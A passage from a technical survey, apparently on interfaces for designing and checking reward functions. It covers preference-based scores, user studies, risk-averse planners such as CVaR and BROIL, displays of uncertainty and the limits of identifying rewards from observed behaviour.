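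The score depends only on the order of the returns, so rescaling has no effect on it. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping also has no effect in tasks that never end, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. The same formula can compare two reward functions. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses it to check learned reward functions against the one built into each environment. Its method scored 0.63 on a task where a simulated humanoid must stand up, and the next best method scored 0.35. On a running task, it scored 0.60 and another method scored 0.88.

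The score counts all disagreements equally. If a reward function for the car reversed a different pair, ranking staying parked above the safe drive, it would also score 0.67, but a car trained on it would never leave the parking space. On the grass maps, someone whose true penalty is 2 prefers the long route on map 1 and the short route on map 2. B ranks both pairs of routes the same way and scores 1. A misranks the routes on map 1, a reward function with a penalty of 5 misranks those on map 2, and both score (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Yet the reward function with a penalty of 5 has 38 times A's regret in the earlier example, where 95% of journeys are like map 2. An interface should therefore list the pairs used to compute the score, with their feature counts.

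### Choosing a reward function with the score

In the first study, on Hungry-Thirsty, each of the 11 practitioners made 12 choices. For four of them, they saw only the formulas and the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. For another four, they also saw the score, and for the other four, they saw both the score and a plot showing how each reward function reordered the trajectories.

| Information | Better reward function chosen | Workload (1–7) | Average time |
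|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, ranking and clips | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| With the score | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| With the score and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not, and the times exclude the work of ranking the trajectories. The plot added little accuracy, but most participants liked having it, and one said it let them "see exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not".

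The test favoured the score in two ways. First, Muslimani and colleagues used a formula in place of a human expert. It ranked the trajectories by how long the agent avoided hunger, and the same measure decided which reward function had trained the better agent. The ranking therefore contained no mistakes and captured exactly what the study measured, neither of which would be true of a human expert's ranking. Second, most of the choices were between a reward function that worked to some extent and one that hardly worked at all. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function averaged fewer than two steps without hunger out of 200, while those trained on the better one averaged between 30 and 52. The study shows that people make good use of a reliable score when the difference is large, but not how they would manage with two decent candidates or an inconsistent expert.

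### Tuning weights with the score

The second study, on Lunar Lander, was harder in both respects, since participants tuned the eight weights themselves and one of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of landings by eye. The six participants who saw the score, which updated after every change, achieved a significantly higher landing rate than the five who saw only the returns (63% against 20%, p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). They also reported a lower average workload (2.8 against 4.1).

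Participants' results varied widely around the averages. Muslimani and colleagues published every participant's final score and landing rate, including the scores that the second group never saw.

| Final score | Participant saw the score | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
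| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.24 | No | 0% |

All three reward functions that scored below 0.6 failed completely, so a low score was a reliable warning. Between 0.6 and 0.75, the score barely predicted the result. The functions at 0.68 and 0.62 had the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and landing safely, but the one that never reached the pad penalised tilting more heavily and also subtracted 0.1 per step for each engine. A table of the two agents' engine use and tilt would be the obvious place to look for the cause. Muslimani and colleagues propose a per-feature version of the score as future work.

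The function that scored 0.73 shows a different limitation. It gave 1,000 for a safe landing and zero for everything else. This ranks recorded landings sensibly, but a learning agent receives no reward until it happens to land, so it has little to learn from. The score measures whether a reward function agrees with the person about finished trajectories. The interface can test whether the function is learnable only by training an agent with it.

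### Which trajectories to rank

A score's usefulness depends on the trajectories it is based on, and it gives no information about a feature that none of them contains. For Hungry-Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues took four trajectories each from poor, middling and good agents, so that the ranking covered different kinds of behaviour.

They also checked how many trajectories were necessary by scoring 54 reward functions on small sets of trajectories and on a set of 1,200. With 12 trajectories, the ranking of the reward functions had an average correlation of 0.83 with the ranking from the full set. They consider this high, but it means roughly one in eleven pairs of reward functions swapped places. With 25 trajectories, the correlation was 0.93.

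More complicated tasks may need more preferences. The racing system in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* used the score to discard unpromising reward functions before training. Its developers later found that the score needed about 100 preferences to predict the winners of later comparisons between agents comfortably better than chance. The system had collected at most 40, so they concluded that the filter had probably done little good. The two findings are closer than they first appear, because ranking 12 trajectories in full gives 66 pairs, but few people will want to rank 12 long races.

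If an expert provides that many judgements, a program can also set the weights. Muslimani and colleagues trained a reward function to maximise a smooth version of the score on the 148 judgements about Lunar Lander. Agents trained with it landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained with the reward functions that participants tuned by hand while seeing the score. It might have been more useful for the participants to judge more landings than to tune the weights.

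### Displays for trade-offs

A table also shows when candidates are good at different things, so that someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another. With two features, the interface can plot each trajectory as a point, with steps on one axis and grass on the other. It can leave out any trajectory if another is better on one feature and no worse on the other. The remaining trajectories are called Pareto optimal, and choosing between them is a matter of preference.

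Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, tested four ways for a person to express such a preference. A robot had to cross a town quickly, stealthily and safely, and a planner had already found the Pareto-optimal paths. Users of the palette mixed three colours, one for each goal, by dragging dabs of paint together. They divided 100 points between the goals with the sliders, and pointed to a spot in a coloured triangle with the prism. These three interfaces highlighted the path on the map that best matched the mixture. The fourth let users draw their own path through waypoints and showed how it compared with the best and worst available.

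Twenty-four people used all four controls. Accuracy was at least 90% with the palette, sliders and prism, and significantly lower with waypoints, which were also slowest. The prism took more time and effort than the palette or sliders because people found it hard to know where in the triangle to click. It also can't handle more than three goals. The participants had written instructions on which trade-off to aim for, such as a quick and safe path. The study therefore shows that people can use these controls to express a preference they already have, but it doesn't test whether the controls help them form one.

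To combine goals with different units, Shaikh and Goodrich rescale each one so that the worst available path gets 0 and the best gets 1. This makes the controls easy to use but can hide the size of the trade-off. On map 1, the short route gets 1 for speed and 0 for sparing the grass, and the long route gets the reverse. The scores on map 2 are the same, although the long route there takes 8 extra steps to spare 2 cells, compared with 6 extra steps to spare 4 on map 1. Someone who sets the sliders to favour grass slightly would get the long route on both maps, even if they would reject it on map 2 after seeing the counts. The original units should therefore stay visible next to the controls.

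A trade-off display can also show behaviour that no choice of weights would produce. Suppose map 1 had a third route, with 10 steps and 2 grass cells. It is Pareto optimal, since the short route crosses more grass and the long route takes more steps. With a step weight of −1 and a penalty of g per grass cell, it beats the long route only if g is below 1 and the short route only if g is above 2. No planner that weights these two features would therefore choose it. A person might well prefer it, for example if a little trampling does no lasting harm. If they picked it from the plot, the designer would learn that the reward function needs another feature, such as the number of grass cells crossed after the first two.

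## Showing risk-averse and risk-neutral plans side by side

While a person is still answering questions, the program has a posterior over many reward functions, so the route it plans depends on how the planner treats the uncertainty. On map 3, the short route has 6 steps, 3 of them on gravel, and the long route has 12 steps and no gravel. Each step gives a reward of −1. The posterior contains four equally likely gravel weights: 0, 0, 0 and −6.

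| Gravel weight | Probability | Return of short route | Return of long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | −6 | −12 |
| −6 | 25% | −24 | −12 |
| Average | | −10.5 | −12 |
| Worst case | | −24 | −12 |

The risk-neutral planner takes the short route, which is better on average. A planner that maximises the worst case takes the long one. Both choices are reasonable given the posterior, since the long route is 6 worse than the short one if the person doesn't mind gravel and 12 better if they do. Seeing both routes lets the person know that the program's estimate of whether they mind gravel is uncertain, and that this uncertainty affects where the robot goes.

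### Uncertainty about the person, or chance in the environment

The same returns could have a different cause. Suppose the program treats it as certain that the person doesn't mind gravel, but on one trip in four a stone damages a wheel, which lowers the return by 18. The short route again has a return of −6 three times out of four and −24 otherwise, so a chart of its returns looks the same.

If the uncertainty is about how much the person minds gravel, 100 trips over it will be either all fine or all bad, and asking the person one question could settle which. If the uncertainty comes from loose stones, about 25 of the 100 trips will go badly, and asking the person more questions won't help. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. A chart of returns should have a label for the kind it shows, such as "we don't know how much you mind gravel" or "the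 robot is sometimes unlucky".

Many risk-averse planners guard against only one of the two kinds of uncertainty, chance or the reward function. BROIL, a standard method for uncertain rewards introduced in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020), averages over chance to get one expected return for each possible reward function, then applies risk aversion only to the differences between those returns. With the loose stones, the short route has an expected return of −10.5 and no remaining uncertainty, so BROIL would take it at any level of risk aversion.

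If several people answer the questions, their disagreements add to the spread. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to rewards on which human annotators disagree. More answers may never remove this kind of spread, because the people may want different things.

### Four planning rules

To score a plan, the program samples reward functions from the posterior and calculates the plan's return G under each. It can combine these returns in at least four ways.

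| Rule | Score of a plan | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | mean(G) | −10.5 | −12 | Short |
| Worst case | min(G) | −24 | −12 | Long |
| Average minus variance | mean(G) − c · var(G), here with c = 0.1 | −16.6 | −12 | Long |
| Conditional value at risk | mean of the worst fraction q of G, here the worst half | −15 | −12 | Long |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average return is the same as planning with the average weights. The average gravel weight here is −1.5, so the risk-neutral plan is the same as if gravel were certain to reduce the return by 1.5 per cell, however widely the possible weights are spread.

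The worst case depends on how many samples the program draws. A weight with a posterior probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10 samples and a 63% chance of appearing in 100. The planner can therefore become more cautious just because someone increased the number of samples.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is less sensitive to a single extreme sample. With a few discrete samples, the cut-off may fall partway through one sample's probability, so Brown and colleagues use a formula that handles this:

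CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (1/q) · mean(max(0, σ − G))].

For the worst half of the short route's returns on map 3, the best σ is −6. The average shortfall below −6 is 0.25 × 18 = 4.5, so the CVaR is −6 − 4.5/0.5 = −15. At q = 0.75 the CVaR is −12 and the routes tie, so a CVaR planner takes the long route for any smaller q. Brown and colleagues prefer CVaR to value at risk, which is only the return at the cut-off. At the worst 30%, the short route's value at risk is −6, which does not reflect the possible return of −24.

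BROIL maximises λ · (average return) + (1 − λ) · CVaR, where CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction of cases. It is risk-neutral at λ = 1 and maximises only CVaR at λ = 0. If the fraction is a quarter or less, the short route on map 3 scores −24 + 13.5λ, and BROIL takes it only when λ is above 0.89.

### What a variance setting means

"Average minus variance" is ambiguous because the program can measure variance in two ways. It can take the variance of the whole return, which is 60.75 for the short route, or add up the variances of the reward in each state. The gravel weight has a variance of 6.75, so three gravel cells give 20.25 by the second method.

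The second figure is smaller because it treats the three cells as separate uncertainties, even though they share one unknown weight. If the person dislikes gravel, all three cells are bad together. The gap widens on longer stretches of gravel because the variance of the return grows with the square of the number of cells.

How a program calculates variance can change the route it chooses. The long route's return is 1.5 lower on average. A program that uses the variance of the return switches from the short route to the long one at c = 1.5/60.75, or about 0.025. A program that adds up the variances of the states switches at about 0.074. At c = 0.05, the first program takes the long route and the second takes the short one, although both use the same posterior.

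The coefficient at which the choice flips also depends on the units. Doubling every weight doubles the averages but quadruples the variances, which halves that coefficient. Large coefficients can also produce nonsensical scores. With c = 1 and the smaller variance, the short route scores −30.75, although its return is never below −24.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, which is about training language models from human feedback. They show that three of these rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

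score = −k · ln(mean(exp(−G/k))).

The score approaches the average return as k grows and the worst-case return as k approaches zero, and it never falls below the worst case. If the returns follow a bell curve, the score equals the average minus the variance divided by 2k. On map 3, the choice of plan changes at k ≈ 22.7, equivalent to a variance coefficient of 0.022, so the bell-curve formula is a good approximation there. Hahami and colleagues warn that small samples give poor estimates of the variance. With five samples, the typical error is about 71%.

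Users learn very little from the label "risk-averse" or from "c = 0.05". The interface should name the rule, state what it measures, and express the setting as a trade-off, such as "gives up 1.5 on average to improve the worst case by 12". A slider could mark the points where the route changes, so the user can see whether the current setting is near one of them.

### Worst cases need a reference point

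Changing only the baseline plan can also reverse a worst-case planner's choice. On map 3, the program could measure each route's return relative to either the long route or the short one.

| Baseline | Route | Gravel weight 0 | Gravel weight −6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | Short | +6 | −12 | −12 |
| Long route | Long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | Short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | Long | −6 | +12 | −6 |

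The worst-case planner takes whichever of the two routes is used as the baseline. The risk-neutral planner is unaffected by the baseline because the average difference between the routes is 1.5 either way. The original table also has a baseline, an imaginary trajectory with no steps and no gravel, whose return is zero under every weight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines when designing a risk-averse planner for inverse reward design. If the baseline is the initial state, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. If the baseline is the average feature counts from training, the robot tends to do what worked in training. The third baseline reflects how much reward is available across all trajectories. The training counts worked best in their tests, probably because the new maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expected the best choice to depend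 on the situation.

They also had to decide whether to find the worst case for the whole trajectory or for each step separately. Suppose a route crosses one cell of gravel and one of mud, and the person's reward is −6 for one terrain and 0 for the other, but the program has no information about which is which. The worst case for the whole trajectory is −6 from terrain. Taking the worst weight at each step gives −12, which is impossible under either reward function. The stepwise method is more pessimistic, but it avoided lava more reliably in their tests. They attribute this to the limited number of sampled reward functions. For each terrain, the stepwise method needs a sample that penalises it heavily, while the whole-trajectory method needs a single sample that penalises all the relevant terrains heavily.

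Brown and colleagues offer a choice of baseline in BROIL. In one test, the agent was given a demonstration that avoided red cells, then planned a route from a part of the grid that the demonstration didn't cover. With no baseline and λ = 0, the agent took a short cut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry large penalties and a shorter route limited the total. When BROIL measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the agent avoided red completely at the same λ, because the demonstrator had walked only on white. Each route was the most cautious plan by its own measure, though most people would probably call the second one the safe one.

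### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their planner in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. The researchers compared a robot that followed the designer's reward function literally with one that inferred a posterior from it and planned for the worst case, and counted how often each entered lava.

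In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain. Training had not determined the weight for lava, so the cautious robot went round it. Another version imitated reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The literal robot might head for the lava, whereas the cautious one went to a target that both sensors agreed on.

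The harder versions had no lava feature. The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these numbers, the cautious robot avoided lava about as well as in the simple versions. When the reward came from a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets, both robots did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target.

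These results show that a posterior and a cautious planner can together prevent an accident that the designer didn't foresee. They don't show how much of the benefit came from the caution, because no robot planned for the average return under the same posterior. They also don't show whether caution made the robot worse at its task, and a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score for avoiding lava.

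### What caution costs and what it gains

The batch extension of active inverse reward design compared a risk-neutral and a risk-averse planner under the same posterior. The risk-neutral planner used the average reward in each state. The risk-averse planner either took the worst case over 10 or 100 samples, or subtracted the variance in each state with a coefficient of 1 or 100. After each batch of questions, each planner chose routes on a set of test maps, and the program measured the regret of those routes under the true reward.

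The risk-averse plans had lower variance than the risk-neutral plans throughout, but higher regret while the program was still uncertain. Both planners reached near-optimal performance at about the same time, once the program had roughly found the true reward. When new features appeared in later batches, the risk-averse plans had about half the variance of the risk-neutral ones. Of the four versions, subtracting the variance with a coefficient of 1 gave the best combination of regret and variance.

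The lower variance is unsurprising because the planner was designed to reduce it. Variance here measures disagreement among the sampled reward functions, so low variance alone is not evidence that the person would be happier. The regret figures are averages, so they would not show whether the cautious planner had avoided a few very bad outcomes. An interface that tests planners with a simulated person should therefore report the worst true regret as well as the average.

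In a later experiment, risk aversion made hardly any difference. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) inferred posteriors from a few expert demonstrations in 100 random grid worlds. The table shows results for policies based on an accurate but slow method of sampling the posterior. A score of 0 is the return of random behaviour, and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward.

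| Planner | True return | Average over posterior | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |

The CVaR planner's return was 4.4 lower on average but 2.2 higher in the worst tenth of cases than that of the planner that maximised the average return. Their true returns were the same within the margin of error. With Bajgar and colleagues' faster approximation of the posterior, the true return was 66.9 for the CVaR planner and 70.8 for the other.

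Risk-averse planning can also improve average performance. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to continuous movement. In one task, a robot had to collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of a grey border, after learning from just three comparisons between demonstrations. The robot collected an average of 1.6 pieces with the risk-neutral planner and 8.4 with the BROIL planner, although both used the same method to infer the posterior. It also spent less time in the grey area with the BROIL planner.

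The average reward function gave about as much reward for being in the white area as for picking up rubbish, so the risk-neutral robot could score well by staying there. Many of the plausible reward functions penalised this, and a cautious planner has to do reasonably well under those too, so collecting rubbish was safer. Javed and colleagues reported results for the best λ they tried, 0.8, so someone who had to set λ in advance might see a smaller benefit.

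Their experiments also show why an interface should offer more than the two extremes. In a navigation task with terrain of uncertain cost, the robot drove straight across at high values of λ, partly avoided the terrain at 0.45 and went almost entirely round it at low values. The policy at λ = 0 had a lower average and a worse CVaR than the one at 0.2, because training became unstable when it concentrated on the worst cases. A plan labelled "most cautious" may therefore be less safe than a moderate one, so the interface should check by scoring every plan with the same measure.

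### Displaying the two plans

The main display should draw both routes on the same map, label each with what its planner maximises, and show a table of feature counts below. Some plans involve random choices. In a factory example by Brown and colleagues, the cautious policy replaces parts of a moderately worn machine only some of the time, whereas the risk-neutral policy never replaces them. A single run can't show how often the cautious policy replaces the parts, so the interface should display the probability of each choice.

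The interface also needs to show how each plan would turn out under the possible true rewards. Brown and colleagues plot each policy's returns in order from worst to best. They also plot average return against CVaR for different values of λ, which shows how much average return is lost for each improvement in the worst cases. These charts suit researchers, but someone choosing a route may find dots easier. For map 3, each route could have 20 dots, one for every 5% of probability. The short route would have 15 dots at −6 and 5 at −24, and the long route would have all 20 at −12. Since the step weight is fixed at −1, the interface can label the axis "as bad as this many ordinary steps".

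*Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions* (2025) notes that summary statistics are a limited basis for reasoning about probability, and that dots and animated random draws help people reason more intuitively. But *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) points out, citing earlier research, that reading a chart correctly doesn't guarantee a good decision.

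Two separate rows of dots also don't show which returns come from the same case. A person could think that the long route does badly too when the short route returns −24. The interface should add a paired comparison showing that the short route is better by 6 in 15 of the 20 cases and worse by 12 in the other 5.

Next, the program should identify the feature that makes the two plans differ. It can fix one weight at a time at its posterior average, plan again with the cautious planner and check whether the two routes match. On map 3, fixing the gravel weight at −1.5 makes the cautious planner take the short route, so gravel is the cause. The caption could read "The cautious plan takes 6 extra steps because there is a 1 in 4 chance that you strongly dislike gravel."

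*ARGUS* (2025), a route planner for military ground vehicles, has a comparable display. It shows a map of risk next to a map of terrain, with a breakdown of how far the route runs through high-risk zones. Its risks come from known threats rather than uncertain preferences, but it is also meant to let the person in charge check why the program chose a route.

### How the display affects the decision

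Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, ran three experiments with a total of 923 people who played the operator of an electrical grid. Participants saw a wind forecast and decided whether to cut the power to prevent a fire. The paper cites earlier studies of the same task in which people were more cautious when the chart showed a 95% interval rather than a 50% interval. The forecast was equally uncertain in both cases, so people may have been reacting to whether the shaded band crossed the danger line.

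A return chart could have the same effect. If the harsh gravel weight had a probability of 20%, a 50% interval for the short route would be a single point at −6, making the route look completely safe, while a 95% interval would stretch down to −24 and make it look alarming. Showing the returns as dots avoids having to choose an interval.

The new experiments tested whether people also take account of a forecaster's confidence in the forecast. They did when the chart stated that confidence in words, and also with some of the visual designs. An interface for reward functions could show confidence too, because the posterior leaves out some kinds of uncertainty, such as whether the list of features is complete. For example, it could put the note "low confidence: no one has checked these weights on rough ground" next to the dots.

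The participants, as grid operators, had fixed costs and a clear threshold, whereas a person using such an interface is the source of the values the program is meant to learn. An alarming chart could distort that person's answers, as visible weights can. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) cites evidence that how a display presents a robot's uncertainty influences users' judgements, so the interface should show the risk charts, like the weights, only after the person has answered.

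### How the plans change after each answer

When the two planners produce different routes, a natural next question is which route the person prefers. Suppose the person compares the routes on map 3, with the usual choice model and β = 0.5.

| | Probability of strong dislike | Short route, average | Short route, worst 10% | Risk-neutral plan | CVaR plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 25% | −10.5 | −24 | Short | Long |
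| After choosing the short route | 0.1% | −6.0 | −6.2 | Short | Short |
| After choosing the long route | 88% | −21.8 | −24 | Long | Long |

The risk-averse and risk-neutral plans converge after one answer, whichever route the person picks. A timeline of both routes would show this and let the person check whether their answer had the effect they intended. If they chose the short route because the long one looked tedious, they could see the risk-averse robot start crossing gravel and correct the answer.

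A strict worst-case planner still takes the long route after the person chooses the short one, because the harsh weight is very unlikely but still possible, so the worst case remains −24. No finite number of answers under this choice model would rule that weight out. In practice the program works with samples, which usually won't include the harsh weight, but the route may then change from one set of samples to the next.

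### Too much caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. A variance penalty is especially prone to this. Suppose the four gravel weights were 0, 0, 0 and +6, so that the person might like gravel. The short route would then have a return of −6 or +12, which beats the long route's −12 in every case. But its variance is still 60.75, so with any coefficient above 0.173 the planner chooses the long route. The worst-case and CVaR rules don't make this mistake. An interface that uses a variance penalty should check whether the rejected plan was better under every sample, and warn the user if it was.

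Those rules can still be too cautious. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. They argue that the right amount of caution depends on the application, since a vacuum cleaner's mistake on an unfamiliar floor pattern would do much less harm than a car's mistake around an unknown object. An interface can help by showing how much a cautious plan loses over ordinary journeys, not just on a map chosen because the plans differ there.

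Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the key to resolving the uncertainty. A cautious planner is the wrong tool for choosing those questions, because it avoids gravel and so won't produce the trajectories that would show whether the person minds it. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives plans a bonus for uncertainty while the agent is learning from preferences. With simulated preferences, the bonus helped the agent learn robot-arm tasks from less experience, on average, than similar planners without it. A real robot might damage something by exploring this way, but an interface can simulate the gravel route safely. It makes sense to choose questions by what the program would learn from the answers, and to use the cautious planner only for deciding what the robot should actually do.

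### A safe-looking plan and the reward behind it

On map 3, the cautious robot takes the long route because the gravel weight is uncertain. The average weight is only −1.5, and three of the four weights give no penalty at all. If a developer copied the average weights into a robot with an ordinary planner, that robot would drive straight across the gravel. Someone who sees the long route might miss this and conclude that the robot has learned to avoid gravel. The interface should therefore describe the route as the result of a posterior and a cautious planner, and show the route an ordinary planner would take with the average reward function.

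The risk-averse planner also accounts only for uncertainty in the posterior. It can avoid a listed feature that no earlier environment contained. But if nobody listed flower beds as a feature, crossing them doesn't affect the variance or the worst case, so both planners may cross them, and their agreement doesn't show that the route is safe.

An overconfident posterior causes similar trouble. Bajgar and colleagues tested an older inference method whose 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states. CVaR planning raised the true return from −22.2 to 36.7, which was still less than half of what either planner achieved with the accurate posterior.

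The best plan can also look dangerous. In the same grid worlds, Bajgar and colleagues used the accurate posterior to score the policy that was best under the true reward. It averaged −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases, compared with 62.1 for the cautious policy, because it passed through states that the demonstrations had never covered. A person who judged the two policies by this figure would have rejected the best one.

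## What the displayed behaviour cannot reveal

A user can watch every route carefully, pick the behaviour they want, and still choose a reward function that later sends the robot the wrong way. The displayed route depends on the map and the planner as well as the reward function, and the display may omit details that matter to the choice.

### Different rewards behind the same routes

Suppose a person wants the robot to go round the grass on map 1 and across it on map 2. Two candidate reward functions produce both routes, one with a penalty of 2 per grass cell and the other with 3.5. From these routes, the person can tell only that the penalty lies between 1.5 and 4, the thresholds of the two maps. On a lawn where avoiding 4 cells of grass takes 10 extra steps, the robot crosses with a penalty of 2 and goes round with a penalty of 3.5. If the true penalty is 2, the second candidate loses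 10 − 8 = 2 in reward on that lawn, although it did what the person wanted on both maps.

Researchers call a reward function partially identifiable when the evidence narrows it down but can't settle it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much various kinds of evidence leave open even with unlimited data. They treat the evidence as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns what an observer would see. Reward functions with the same output form a group, and more evidence of the same kind will never separate the members of a group. Whether this matters depends on what the person wants to do with the reward function, which they write as a second function g. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

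f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In the running example, f returns the routes on maps 1 and 2, and g returns the route on the map where the robot will work.

| Penalty per grass cell | Routes on maps 1 and 2 | New map, threshold 1 | New map, threshold 2.5 | New map, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Short, short | Depends on penalty | Short | Short |
| 1.5 to 4 | Long, short | Long | Depends on penalty | Short |
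| Above 4 | Long, long | Long | Long | Depends on penalty |

Someone who has established that the penalty is in the middle row knows enough to use the robot on the new maps with thresholds of 1 and 5, but not on the one with a threshold of 2.5. (Rescaling is harmless on all of them, since it changes no route.)

Skalse and colleagues found that an optimal agent's trajectories are more ambiguous about its reward than almost any other evidence. An interface that displays these trajectories still shows viewers everything they need if the robot will work in the displayed environment and only its best behaviour there matters. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the robot works in a different environment.

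More routes don't help if two features always occur together. Suppose all the grass on the displayed maps is damp and no other ground is. A penalty of 3 for grass, a penalty of 3 for damp ground, and any split of the 3 between them then give the same returns. The earlier check for features whose count never differs would miss this, because both counts differ between routes. A more thorough check tabulates the differences in feature counts, with one row per displayed comparison, and looks for weights, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of every row zero. In this example, +1 for grass and −1 for damp ground are such weights. Adding any multiple of them to a candidate's weights leaves every comparison unchanged, so the program should warn the designer, who can add dry grass to a map.

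### When the odds change

A less obvious ambiguity arises when outcomes are random, because two different reward functions can have the same average. Suppose the robot can cross a ditch on a plank or take a detour, which has a reward of −4. Reward P gives −1 for a safe crossing and −11 for a fall, while reward Q gives −2 either way. In dry weather the robot falls once in ten crossings, so the average for crossing under P is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−11) = −2, the same as under Q. A planner that maximises average return therefore takes the plank under both. In wet weather the robot falls half the time. The average for crossing is then −6 under P and still −2 under Q, so only the robot following P takes the detour.

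Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose some actions have different odds of leading to each outcome in two environments. For any true reward, another reward function gives the same average reward for every action in the first environment, but any chosen averages in the second for the actions whose odds differ. Evidence that depends only on the averages in the first environment, such as the agent's policy there, therefore can't guarantee good behaviour in the second. The proof relies on rewards that depend on an action's outcome, so it doesn't apply if the designer scores only the action itself.

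Comparing individual runs avoids the problem in this example. A fall scores 10 lower than a safe crossing under P but the same under Q, so a person's preference between a run that ends in the ditch and one that doesn't is evidence of which reward is closer to theirs. The interface should deliberately show such outcomes, even if they are rare, and plan again with different odds before anyone approves a candidate.

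### Working back from the person's choices

In theory, the program could learn the exact grass penalty from map 1 alone by counting the person's mistakes. With β = 0.5, someone whose penalty is 2 picks the long route 73% of the time, and someone whose penalty is 3 picks it 95% of the time. A person who errs in this way reveals more than one who never errs, because perfect answers show only which route the person prefers, not by how much. Skalse and colleagues prove this but warn that the result depends heavily on the precise form of the errors and on unlimited data. In practice, nobody answers the same question hundreds of times with independent mistakes.

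Any program that infers a reward from behaviour assumes some rule for how rewards produce behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that this rule will never be exactly right for human beings. Most programs assume, for instance, that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, although a large body of behavioural research suggests otherwise. Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models led to smaller ones.

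Learning a model of the person and the reward together from the same behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. Someone who walks straight across the grass may not mind it, or may mind it but plan only a few steps ahead, and the walk fits both explanations. Skalse and Abate cite earlier proofs that a program which prefers the simplest combined explanation will always have degenerate solutions available. A more modest precaution is to recalculate the posterior under several models of the person, with different values of β and different assumptions about discounting. If a weight changes a lot between models, the answers haven't really determined it.

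### One reward, several training methods

An interface can identify the reward function and planner that produced each route, but a viewer may still attribute the planner's effects to the reward function. Suppose the grass on the short route of map 1 covers steps 2 to 5. Without discounting, the robot crosses the grass under A. With γ = 0.8, the short route has a return of −6.1 under A and the long one −4.7, so the robot takes the long route. Discounting reduces the total penalty for the six extra steps at the end of that route to about that of one undiscounted step. A viewer who didn't know about the discount would conclude that A has a heavy grass penalty.

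Learning algorithms cause bigger discrepancies, because they may not find the best policy. Booth and colleagues tested this on Hungry-Thirsty by training agents on 5,196 reward functions with different discount factors and learning rates. They ranked the reward functions by how long the agents avoided hunger during training, and the rankings from different settings were barely correlated, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Random variation in training pulls such correlations towards zero, but it doesn't explain the extreme cases. One reward function did very badly with a discount factor of 0.99 and well with 0.8, and this held up when Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison 1,000 times.

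They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions written by the experts in their study. One of these functions gave −0.1 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.2 when it was only hungry, 0.5 when it was only thirsty and 1 when it was neither. Agents trained on it with the algorithm DDQN spent a total of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or about 46 of the 200 steps in each episode. With A2C the total was 107, so those agents almost never ate. The gap was smaller in a repeat with 30 agents for each algorithm, but still significant. If an interface had shown only the A2C agents, any sensible viewer would have rejected this reward function.

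Experts had the same problem when they designed rewards by trial and error. Of the 30 in the study, 22 tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least on the easiest layout. Booth and colleagues then trained agents on every reward function those 22 had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 experts (68%), an abandoned reward function beat the submitted one by a clear margin with at least one algorithm. One expert abandoned a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

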